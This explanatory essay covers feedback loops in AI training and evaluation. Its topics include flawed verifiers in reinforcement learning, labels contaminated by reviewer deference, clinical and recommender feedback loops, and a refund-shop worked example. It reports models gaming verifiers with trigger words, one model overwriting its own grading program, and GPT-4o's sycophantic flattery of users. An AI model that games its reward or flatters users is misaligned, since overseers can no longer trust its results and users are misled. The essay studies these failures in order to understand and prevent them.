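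A flat share is roughly what one would expect if a repeated error earns the same reward as a correct answer. Rad and colleagues' formula, which uses a single acceptance rate for all wrong answers, predicts a decline instead. However, the training may have been too short to show one.

Training does not seem to have taught the models these errors. Before training, they already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that the original tests accepted. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong answers were different programs, so the model had not converged on one program that happened to pass.

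### Random mistakes and reliable tricks

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used the same set of problems but made the errors random. Each time the larger model Qwen3 8B answered a problem, there was a fixed probability $p$ that all the test results for that group of answers would be reversed. A reversal turns every advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is

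$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

This still points in the right direction when $p$ is below one half. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score on new problems stayed within one point of its score with correct verdicts. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. The evaluation used only 90 test problems and a few runs per setting, so the true losses could be somewhat larger.

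Reversing the verifier's verdicts on individual answers appeared to do more damage than reversing them for whole groups, because it changes which answers in a group look best. At a 10% error rate, individual reversals lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while group reversals lowered it to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues point out that neither kind of noise represents a verifier that keeps making the same kind of mistake.

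They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the rewards the verifier gave kept rising. Both verifiers accepted more than 90% of correct answers. They did only one run with each verifier, and the experiment doesn't show which of the smaller verifier's mistakes caused the decline.

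Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such blind spots on purpose. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, which made it easy to know the right answer, and gave the verifier one flaw at a time. After 500 steps, the models answered the following shares of new questions correctly:

| Verifier's flaw | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
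| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

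A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by at most about six points, while one that accepted every answer containing a particular word lowered them by between 21 and 91 points. When the verifier accepted near misses, almost every answer passed after about 50 steps. That left nothing to compare within a group, so learning stopped.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models answered differently when using them. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept their usual reasoning and put the word in front. With "python", they wrote code and then made up its output, so training reinforced a method that gave wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with about 60 short phrases. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if answers containing it were worse than average, and to a plateau if they were better. Rare phrases that appeared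 in worse answers usually disappeared before they could do harm.

The initial error rate therefore did not predict the outcome well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right value halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it made the models perform worse than accepting near misses on both sides, because it pushed the models consistently in one direction. The flaw triggered by the word "python" did not affect an instruction-tuned model, because that model never used the word.

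How reliably a trick works matters too. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally, probably because correct answers, which always passed, soon earned more reward.

Repeated false negatives did much less damage because the models could find other ways to give correct answers that the verifier accepted. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. A model has no such workaround if the verifier rejects every correct answer to some kind of question, as when a reviewer overturns every refund on a late delivery.

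### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments used different models and training times as well as different errors:

| | Model size (parameters) | Training steps | Errors | Loss in accuracy or test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 8 billion | About 260 | Random, new each time | About 2 points at 30% noise |
| Zhang | 1.5 billion | 400 | Particular wrong programs for particular problems | 0.2 points |
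| Egashira and colleagues | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 | One flaw that works on every question | 16 to 91 points |

Model size and training time alone don't explain the gap between the last two rows. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in the last row was hardly larger than Zhang's and trained for only 100 more steps, yet it collapsed. Egashira and colleagues also saw this pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model after 250 steps.

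The pattern of errors explains this better. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP problem is useless for the next, so the model has no general habit to learn. The word "python" worked on every question, so every group of answers that contained it trained the model in the same direction. But Zhang's result covers only small models and short problems, and more capable models might find weaknesses that many test suites share.

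Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of 58 studies. They find that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors a model can learn to trigger can stop or reverse it. Errors tied to particular inputs, like those in Zhang's experiment, either reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm. But random errors can also cause collapse, as happened with Llama-3.1-8B when a random 30% of questions had their rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

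The survey also includes collapses that nobody caused on purpose. In one experiment, the verifier was a language model that tended to approve answers that began with a typical reasoning phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another, a small model that could overwrite the program grading its code did so in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

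The refund shop could have either kind of repeated error. If the reviewer misjudges only late deliveries, the damage is limited to those cases, because the agent can't make more parcels arrive late. But if he accepts any refusal that looks as plausible as the one about the lamp, the agent could learn to give every customer the same excuse.

### When users' approval becomes the reward

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and quickly withdrew it because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

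The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the others OpenAI uses in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It acknowledges that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers. The users were acting as verifiers, so a thumbs-up for an agreeable but wrong answer is a false positive. Agreeing with the user also works in almost any conversation, so it is more like the "python" trick than a gap in the tests for one problem.

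The checks before release did not stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. The update reached all users on April 25. The problem was clear two days later, and on April 28 OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concludes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

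This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. But the case shows how a flawed reward can also weaken the test meant to catch it. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to do well on that same kind of feedback.

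## What if reviewers have seen the model's answer before they correct it?

The refund reviewer accepted the agent's refusal to refund the lamp because it looked valid. He might well have accepted a decision to grant the refund too. If so, the stored label depends on the agent's answer as well as on the facts. This makes it a contaminated label, a recorded judgment that the model's output helped determine. An independent label comes from someone the output has not influenced.

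A model's output can contaminate labels in two ways. A reviewer may defer to a wrong output, which makes the record wrong. Or somebody may act on the output and change what happens, so the record is accurate but describes events the model has influenced. For example, a hospital alert may lead doctors to treat a patient who then never gets worse, and the record will show an alert with no emergency after it.

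### How 53% becomes 72%

Suppose the shop also has a model that flags fraudulent refund claims. Of 1,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent. The model flags all 100, along with 90 honest ones. A reviewer who can see the flags clears 54 of the honest claims but leaves the other 36 flagged.

| The 190 flagged claims | Fraudulent | Honest | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reality | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| In the shop's records | 136 | 54 | 72% |

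Precision is the share of flags that are right. If the true precision is $\pi$ and the reviewer lets a share $d$ of the false alarms stand, the shop measures

$$\pi + d(1-\pi)$$

Here $d$ is 0.4. If the reviewer became less careful and $d$ rose to 0.6, measured precision would rise to 81% with no change in the model.

Retraining makes the gap wider. Suppose that a model trained on correct labels would still raise 54 false alarms per 1,000 claims, and that one trained on the shop's records also repeats every false alarm that the reviewer let stand. The number of false alarms $F$ then follows

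$$F_{t+1} = d\,F_t + 54$$

and settles at $54/(1-d)$, the same multiplication that turned a \$1 bias into \$5 in the scratched-goods example.

| Share of false alarms left standing, $d$ | False alarms per 1,000 claims | True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 65% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 90 | 53% | 72% |
| 0.8 | 270 | 27% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 540 | 16% | 92% |

The model looks better as it gets worse. The number of corrections doesn't reveal the problem either, because the reviewer clears exactly 54 claims per round in every row.

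### How far do people follow a suggestion?

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was to label 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination, using 20 themes. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without AI help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

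People who worked alone agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels, while people who saw its suggestions agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. This made the model look better. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct labels that the model finds, was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its answers. Llama 3.1 gained about as much when people reviewed its suggestions.

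The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The unassisted groups found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while the assisted groups found it in 19.

Agreement among reviewers doesn't protect against the model's errors, because the same suggestion influences all of them. All five annotators chose the same label as GPT-4 in 8% of cases when they couldn't see its labels, and in 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. The annotators worked no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

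These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might hold to their own views more firmly. The task also had no answer key, so some of the shift may have been improvement. A refund decision has a right answer, which should make deference less common but also means that deferring to a wrong decision always produces an error.

### False alarms that come true

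The problem is more serious in hospitals, where a prediction can change whether a patient lives. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient will die. The doctors believe it and switch from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital records a death, which makes the prediction look correct, and the next model trains on that record.

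In these clinical studies, a false positive is a wrong prediction that an event will occur, here a death. Let $y$ be 1 if the patient would have died anyway and 0 otherwise. The recorded label is

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } y = 0,\ \text{the model predicts death and } z = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is 1 with probability $p$. This probability represents how often a false positive becomes the recorded outcome, and it is 1 if doctors follow every prediction and the patient always dies as a result. False negatives don't change labels under this rule. A patient who is going to die whatever the doctors do receives treatment and dies anyway.

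Adam and colleagues applied the rule to about 31,000 real intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019, retraining their models as the years passed. An updated model did much better than one left unchanged since 1997 when the labels were correct, but worse when labels were flipped.

AUC, a common measure of model quality, did not reveal the problem. It is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. In one test with a simple linear model, AUC stayed level over 50 updates while the false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, kept rising. Flipped labels had barely changed the order in which the model ranked patients, but they had shifted the cutoff above which it predicted death. The researchers reset the cutoff after each update to keep the false positive rate at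 20%, but they had to use the recorded labels, which counted some of the model's own false positives as deaths.

Simulated doctors who trusted the model less slowed the damage. The researchers also simulated doctors whose trust fell as the model's false positive rate rose. This helped when the model was XGBoost but not when it was a random forest. The random forest's cutoff rose so quickly that its false positive rate fell on the old, clean data, and because the simulated doctors judged the model by those data, they kept trusting it.

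Real doctors may not know the false positive rate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that doctors see alerts one patient at a time. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Cutoffs, model size and updates

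A second simulation study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined which engineering choices affect the damage. Most of the study assumes the worst case, $p = 1$.

The cutoff mattered a great deal. Choosing the one with the best initial F1 score gave a false positive rate of 0.19 on the intensive-care data. The researchers proposed first deciding what score would be clinically acceptable, then choosing the cutoff that reaches that score with the fewest false positives. This gave a rate of 0.09, and after the first few years the model usually performed better with this cutoff.

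Correcting errors afterward worked even better. One comparison paired a model that had a false positive rate of 0.2 and a random half of its false positives corrected with a model that had a stricter cutoff, a rate of 0.1 and no corrections. Both started with about the same number of flipped labels, but the corrected model deteriorated considerably less. A stricter cutoff removes only borderline errors and leaves the ones the model is most confident about, whereas random correction removes some of every kind. A human reviewer's errors may be less random than this, especially if the reviewer defers most to confident predictions.

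A network with four hidden layers eventually beat logistic regression when the labels were clean, but at a false positive rate of 0.2 it deteriorated much faster than logistic regression did, because it had enough capacity to fit the flipped labels. At a rate of 0.1, model size made no clear difference. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the damage substantially.

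On income data, how often the model was updated made no significant difference when it kept all its old data, including the original clean set. Frequent updates did more harm when a sliding window discarded old data. The earlier study likewise found that retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst options, although other researchers had recommended it for hospital data that change over time.

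### Which labels to throw away

In both studies, the most effective practical remedy on the intensive-care data was to drop from the retraining data every new patient whom the model had predicted would die. This crude filter removes every flipped label, because they all come from such patients. In the earlier study, it worked almost as well as removing only the flipped labels, which is possible in a simulation but not in a hospital.

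Discarding the flagged claims also removes the correct predictions. If the shop discarded all 190, it would lose all 100 cases of fraud along with the 36 wrong labels. The next model would learn nothing about what fraud looks like beyond what was in the original data.

More selective methods did worse. One gave less weight to training examples that hurt performance on a clean validation set. It came second on the intensive-care data, but was worse than doing nothing when no labels had been flipped. A statistical adjustment for the known false positive rate, which takes little computation, came third. Discarding only low-confidence predictions helped a little in the later study, but in the earlier one it was worse than discarding positive cases at random.

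Searching for individual flipped labels mostly failed. On credit data, none of the three methods Adam and colleagues tried did better than chance. A randomly wrong label often stands out because it differs from the labels on similar cases, while a flipped label matches what the model already predicts.

### Predictions that look wrong because they worked

A correct prediction can also damage the data. If a model warns that a patient will die and the warning leads doctors to save her, the hospital records a survivor who looked like a patient about to die. The next model trained on those records learns that such patients are safer than they would be without the warning.

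Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyze what happens when each new risk score replaces the last. They compare it to flu vaccination. A high estimated risk leads to widespread vaccination, the following year's risk looks low, and someone might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary. Let $\rho_e$ be the score for a certain kind of patient in round $e$. Doctors intervene more when the score is higher, so the next score is a decreasing function of the current one:

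$$\rho_{e+1} = h(\rho_e)$$

For example, suppose the patient's risk is 60% without extra care, and that extra care reduces it by a fraction equal to the score, so $h(\rho) = 0.6(1-\rho)$. The first score, 60%, leads to enough care to cut the risk to 24%. The second score is therefore 24%, so the patient gets less care and her risk rises to 46%. The scores continue to 33% and 40%, and settle at 37.5%. That score is accurate as long as the hospital uses it, but it is the risk after the care that the score leads to. Anyone who read it as the risk without extra care would underestimate that risk by more than a third.

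If doctors respond strongly enough, the scores never settle. Suppose a score of 60% leads to care that removes the risk entirely. The next score is zero, the patient gets no extra care, her risk returns to 60%, and the cycle repeats. Liley and colleagues prove that the scores approach a permanent cycle between two values if the slope of $h$ at its balance point is $-1$ or steeper. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse predictions in use.

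In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate doctors preventing the outcomes a model predicts. They criticize earlier work on such feedback loops for assuming that doctors rigidly follow wrong predictions. In their own simulations, doctors mainly act on correct ones. At the end of each of ten periods, they retrained a model that predicts death in intensive care, with a cutoff that caught 90% of deaths.

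The main measure was specificity, the share of survivors whom the model correctly expects to survive. When doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model had correctly predicted, average specificity over all the retrainings was 0.48, compared with 0.60 when the model had no effect on care. When they prevented 50%, it was 0.41. Preventing ten times as many deaths lowered specificity by only another 0.07, so something else may have contributed to the first drop, perhaps the simulation's assumption that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe would die of neglect. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, which covers the published version of the study, reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining.

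Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that helps doctors prevent kidney injury, which prevents some deaths. A new model for predicting death, trained on the resulting records, had a specificity of 0.54 to 0.58 instead of 0.63. Leaving out the patients whose care a prediction had changed, or marking them in the data, only partly fixed the problem. Both remedies require knowing who those patients are, and in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems start tracking them.

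Prevented deaths make a model underestimate risk, while false alarms that come true make it overestimate risk. A hospital could have both problems at once, and its total recorded deaths might still look normal.

### One hospital's alerts

Evidence from models in real use is scarce. One such model is CHARTwatch, which has been running since October 2020 and predicts which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. *From compute to care* reports that it updates its predictions every hour and sends alerts to doctors' phones. Colacci, Adam and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts with surveys and chart reviews in a conference poster, *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. The doctors had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. This is far from the full trust assumed in the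 worst-case simulations.

The researchers then simulated retraining under a range of assumptions. The hospital's experience was closest to the case in which an alert prevents the bad outcome 10% of the time. They concluded that contamination would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% per retraining, but that the changes would add up. Leaving out patients who had an alert and no bad outcome might help.

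This is reassuring about a single retraining, but the AUC may understate the change in the hospital's false alarm rate. In the linear model, AUC stayed level while false positives multiplied, and in the simulations of prevented deaths it changed less than specificity did.

### Does the reviewer's own judgment change?

So far, we have assumed that reviewers judge as well as they did before once they stop looking at the model's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this assumption in experiments with 1,401 people.

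In the first, 50 people saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "sad" 65% of the time. The network amplified the bias because the labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "sad" every time, just as a model that always picks the most likely label calls every health worker a nurse. A slightly biased reviewer may therefore do more harm if their answers are also inconsistent.

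New participants then worked with the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They changed it in 33% of disagreements, compared with 11% when the other answers came from a person. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted. They chose "sad" 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% by the last block of trials. People who worked with other people's answers showed no such change.

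Part of the effect came from participants' belief that the answers were an AI's. Participants became less biased when told that the AI's answers came from a person, and somewhat biased when told that human answers came from an AI.

The influence can also make people's judgments more accurate. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error of their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects relative to how much each could have changed the estimates, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Reviewers may therefore not notice when an agent's mistake has influenced their own judgment.

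However, Glickman and Sharot tested only one pass through the loop, from people to a network to new people. They didn't train a second network on the shifted answers, so the snowball effect they describe is an inference. Their tasks were also quick perceptual judgments, whereas a refund reviewer can look up the policy, and doing so would presumably protect him.

### When everyone consults the same model

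*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) mathematically models a population that learns from an AI while the AI learns from the population. Everyone tries to estimate the same number and regularly gets a new, noisy measurement of it. Each person tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as new evidence, but it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice and become overconfident. The AI then learns this inflated confidence from them.

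Let $n$ be the number of people, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges to the truth if

$$n\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 \le 1$$

and that otherwise the group is certain to miss it. Above the limit, each trip around the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions, while new measurements add only a fixed amount. Early random errors therefore never wash out, and confidence keeps growing.

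Suppose both weights are 0.3. With ten reviewers, the product of the two weights and the number of reviewers is 0.9, and the group finds the truth. With twelve it is 1.08, and the group locks in an error. Any larger group would do the same if the weights stayed fixed, but the researchers acknowledge that people tend to give less weight to each member of a larger group. The result also requires that nobody ever notices the double counting.

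They also simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each with an opinion on a question from an online debating forum. In every round, another copy summarized all the opinions and presented itself as an authority. On all four questions, the opinions started out diverse and ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen but doesn't measure how likely it is among people, because the instructions told the 100 copies how much to trust the authority and they received no outside evidence.

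Finally, the researchers looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over roughly a year. They measured how varied the users' messages were on morality, politics and religion, and tested whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The trend in their main measure turned downward at all three switches they could test. Overall, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

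The causal claim assumes that nothing else changed abruptly at the same time. But a new version differs from the old one in more than its newer human data, and any of those other differences could change what people type. Messages are also an indirect measure of beliefs, and a loss of variety doesn't mean the remaining beliefs are false. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They suggest randomized experiments, which AI companies are best placed to run.

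### Getting a judgment of the reviewer's own

Some ways of organizing reviews encourage deference to the model more than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-generated suggestions for emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a wrong suggestion. Others also had to supply the right figure, and they accepted more wrong suggestions. This is a problem for correction loops, because the replacement is the most useful part of a correction. The shop might do better to have one person mark errors and another correct them, though the experiment did not test that arrangement.

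Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes towards AI predicted performance better than age or other demographic factors, and skeptics caught more errors. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week or more before the task but couldn't assign them at random, so making reviewers more skeptical wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

A more direct approach is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has given one. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset for inferring facts about speakers from what they say, did this to compare the two answers without losing the human one. The model's answers were still useful afterwards for finding what people had missed. In the rechecked cases, people's earlier labels were usually right but often missed about half of what they should have included. One person overlooked an Italian remark that something didn't look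 vegetarian, which the model had caught. The rechecked cases were mostly ones where the model and the earlier labels disagreed, so the true rate of omissions is probably lower.

Adam and colleagues suggest that hospitals do something similar by recording a doctor's opinion just before and just after the prediction appears, for a random sample of patients. The difference shows how much the model influences the doctor, and the hospital can leave unreliable predictions out of the training data. Doing this for every patient would disrupt the work too much.

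Earlier answers can still influence a reviewer when the current one is hidden. The participants who judged the faces always answered first, and their answers still moved towards the network's. A reviewer who has spent months reading refusals that count from the order date may start counting that way himself. The shop would get a more independent label from someone who has never worked with the agent.

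## What if only some outputs are ever reviewed?

Even a reviewer who has never worked with the agent can correct only the decisions they read. In the refund shop, the reviewer reads 200 of the 1,000 decisions made each week. The shop picks these at random, so they are a fair sample of the rest. If a manager thought this wasteful and sent the reviewer to where errors had turned up before, the shop would have selective labels, meaning that a decision's chance of review depends on what kind of decision it is or on what earlier reviews found.

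Recommender systems have this problem by design. A film service can record whether a user watched a film it recommended, but it learns little about films it never showed. If it wrongly rates a film as unappealing and stops showing it, it gets no clicks that could reveal the mistake.

### Simulated recommenders

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues started with a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, let simulated users pick films from its lists, and added the picks to the data. Over the rounds, all three algorithms they tried shifted toward recommending more popular films, and the users' lists combined included fewer different films.

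Suppose the films in $|D|$ ratings have an average popularity of $\bar P$, and the recommended films exceed that average by $\theta$. Adding $K$ picks raises the average to

$$\bar P + \frac{K\theta}{|D| + K}$$

The next recommender starts from this higher average and exceeds it again. The argument depends on recommended films always being more popular, on average, than the films in the data behind them. The simulated users also chose films by position on the list, regardless of taste, so they couldn't correct the bias by ignoring popular films they disliked. Women had supplied a quarter of the ratings, and their recorded tastes changed more than men's, although nobody's actual tastes had changed.

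In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed preferences, so they could compare each recommender with an ideal one that knew those preferences. When they trained the recommenders once, halfway through 100 rounds, similar users' choices briefly became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to its level. When they retrained after every round from the tenth on, all four realistic algorithms made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This extra similarity kept growing, but users didn't get more out of their choices. The users who were worst off compared with the ideal had generally become most like their nearest neighbor.

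*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user whose interest in an item changes each time they click or ignore a recommendation for it. With 100 items and five recommendations at a time, every algorithm except random selection quickly narrowed to five items. The narrowing was faster when the recommender had perfect information about the user's interests. Constant random exploration and a steady supply of new items worked best against the narrowing. But adding a little randomness to the perfectly informed recommender sped it up, because the recommender then found items that attracted the user more strongly. Even random recommendations eventually drove interests to extremes, because the researchers assumed that interests respond this way.

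### What happens on real platforms

These results all come from simulations, and experiments with real users give a more mixed picture. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the existing recommender, while the other got each improvement as Netflix released it. In the second group, a standard index of concentration was 5.7% lower for recommendations and 1.2% lower for plays. Viewing moved from the most popular 5% of titles to moderately popular ones.

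The least popular half of the catalog gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, attribute this to a lack of data about those titles, which one would expect from selective feedback. But the experiment compared an older recommender with a newer one, not a feedback loop with no loop, so it can't show how much concentration the loop had already caused.

Effects on political attitudes also appear small, at least at first. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments in which nearly 9,000 people in total used an imitation of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so slower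 effects remain possible.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, suggest why studies of variety disagree. They simulated shoppers and music listeners using real data from Amazon and Last.fm, and retrained the recommenders periodically. At the end, users who followed more recommendations could have more varied consumption than users who followed fewer. But each user's variety fell over time with every recommender, so a comparison at a single moment can hide a decline. How often users followed recommendations mainly affected the level of variety, not the trend, so some of the decline may come from the simulated users, who made most of their independent choices from popular items and their own past favorites.

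A campaign that backfired provides more direct evidence that missing feedback matters. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform that had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform slightly raised the clips' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m., until one clip had appeared in the user's feed. In a sample of 200,000 users, late-night use was 14.75% higher in this group than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6% to 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks.

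Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment, so their ordinary behavior gave no sign that they would watch more. One extra clip supplied that evidence, and the recommender then changed the rest of the feed, for example by raising the share of gaming videos by about 4%. The platform randomized the clips but not what the recommender learned from them, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

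### Patrols that follow earlier patrols

A manager who allocates reviewers has much the same problem as a police chief who allocates patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models patrols with an urn of red and black balls, one color for each of two districts. Every day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that color. The balls represent police records, which determine where officers go and therefore what they can discover.

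If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the records never show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

Now suppose that half of the refund shop's 1,000 weekly requests concern damaged goods and half concern missing parcels. The agent gets 10% of the damage claims wrong and 11% of the missing-parcel claims. The reviewer catches every error he sees, and the shop divides each week's 200 reviews in proportion to the errors he found the week before. Starting from an even split, the average results are:

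| Week | Reviews of damage claims | Reviews of missing parcels | Errors found, damage | Errors found, missing parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 95 | 105 | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 110 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| 11 | 56 | 144 | 5.6 | 15.9 |
| 25 | 18 | 182 | 1.8 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 198 | 0.2 | 21.8 |

The ratio of missing-parcel reviews to damage reviews grows by 10% a week. By week 50, almost all recorded errors concern missing parcels, yet the agent still makes 50 errors a week on damage claims. In practice, damage reviews could end much sooner. In week 25, there is a 15% chance that all 18 of them find nothing wrong. The shop would then stop reviewing damage claims, and no later review could show that this was a mistake.

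If the shop counted every error it had ever found instead of only last week's, the split would change far more slowly, taking more than a century to reach the week 11 figures. But the effects of early luck would also last longer. If the shop happened to find 15 errors on damage claims and 5 on missing parcels in the first week, damage claims would still get about two thirds of the reviews a year later, despite having the lower error rate.

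The urn model also assumes that patrols don't change the crime rate. In a correction loop, though, reviewing missing parcels should make the agent better at handling them. Once its error rate on missing parcels fell below 10%, reviews would start shifting back to damage claims, provided the shop was still reviewing some of those.

### Errors that someone else reports

Customers can report errors that the reviewer never sees. Suppose they report one error in five, or 10 a week on damage claims and 11 on missing parcels, and the shop adds these reports to the reviewer's findings. If $x$ is the share of reviews that goes to damage claims, the split stops changing when

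$$x = \frac{20x + 10}{20x + 10 + 22(1-x) + 11}$$

The 20 and 22 are the numbers of errors that would be found if all 200 reviews went to one type. The solution is $x = 0.45$, so missing parcels get 55% of the reviews, although they account for 52% of the errors.

| Share of errors that customers report | Share of reviews that goes to missing parcels |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2% | 72% |
| 20% | 55% |

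Even a few customer reports prevent the runaway result, but they don't remove the distortion, which is larger when the error rates differ more. If the agent got 30% of missing-parcel claims wrong and customers still reported one error in five, those claims would account for 75% of all errors but get 87% of the reviews.

The reports also have to be representative. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, but acknowledge that real reporting is uneven. Customers are likely to complain about a wrongly refused refund but not about one they didn't deserve. If most errors on damage claims were overpayments, customers' reports would make the agent look more accurate on those claims than it is.

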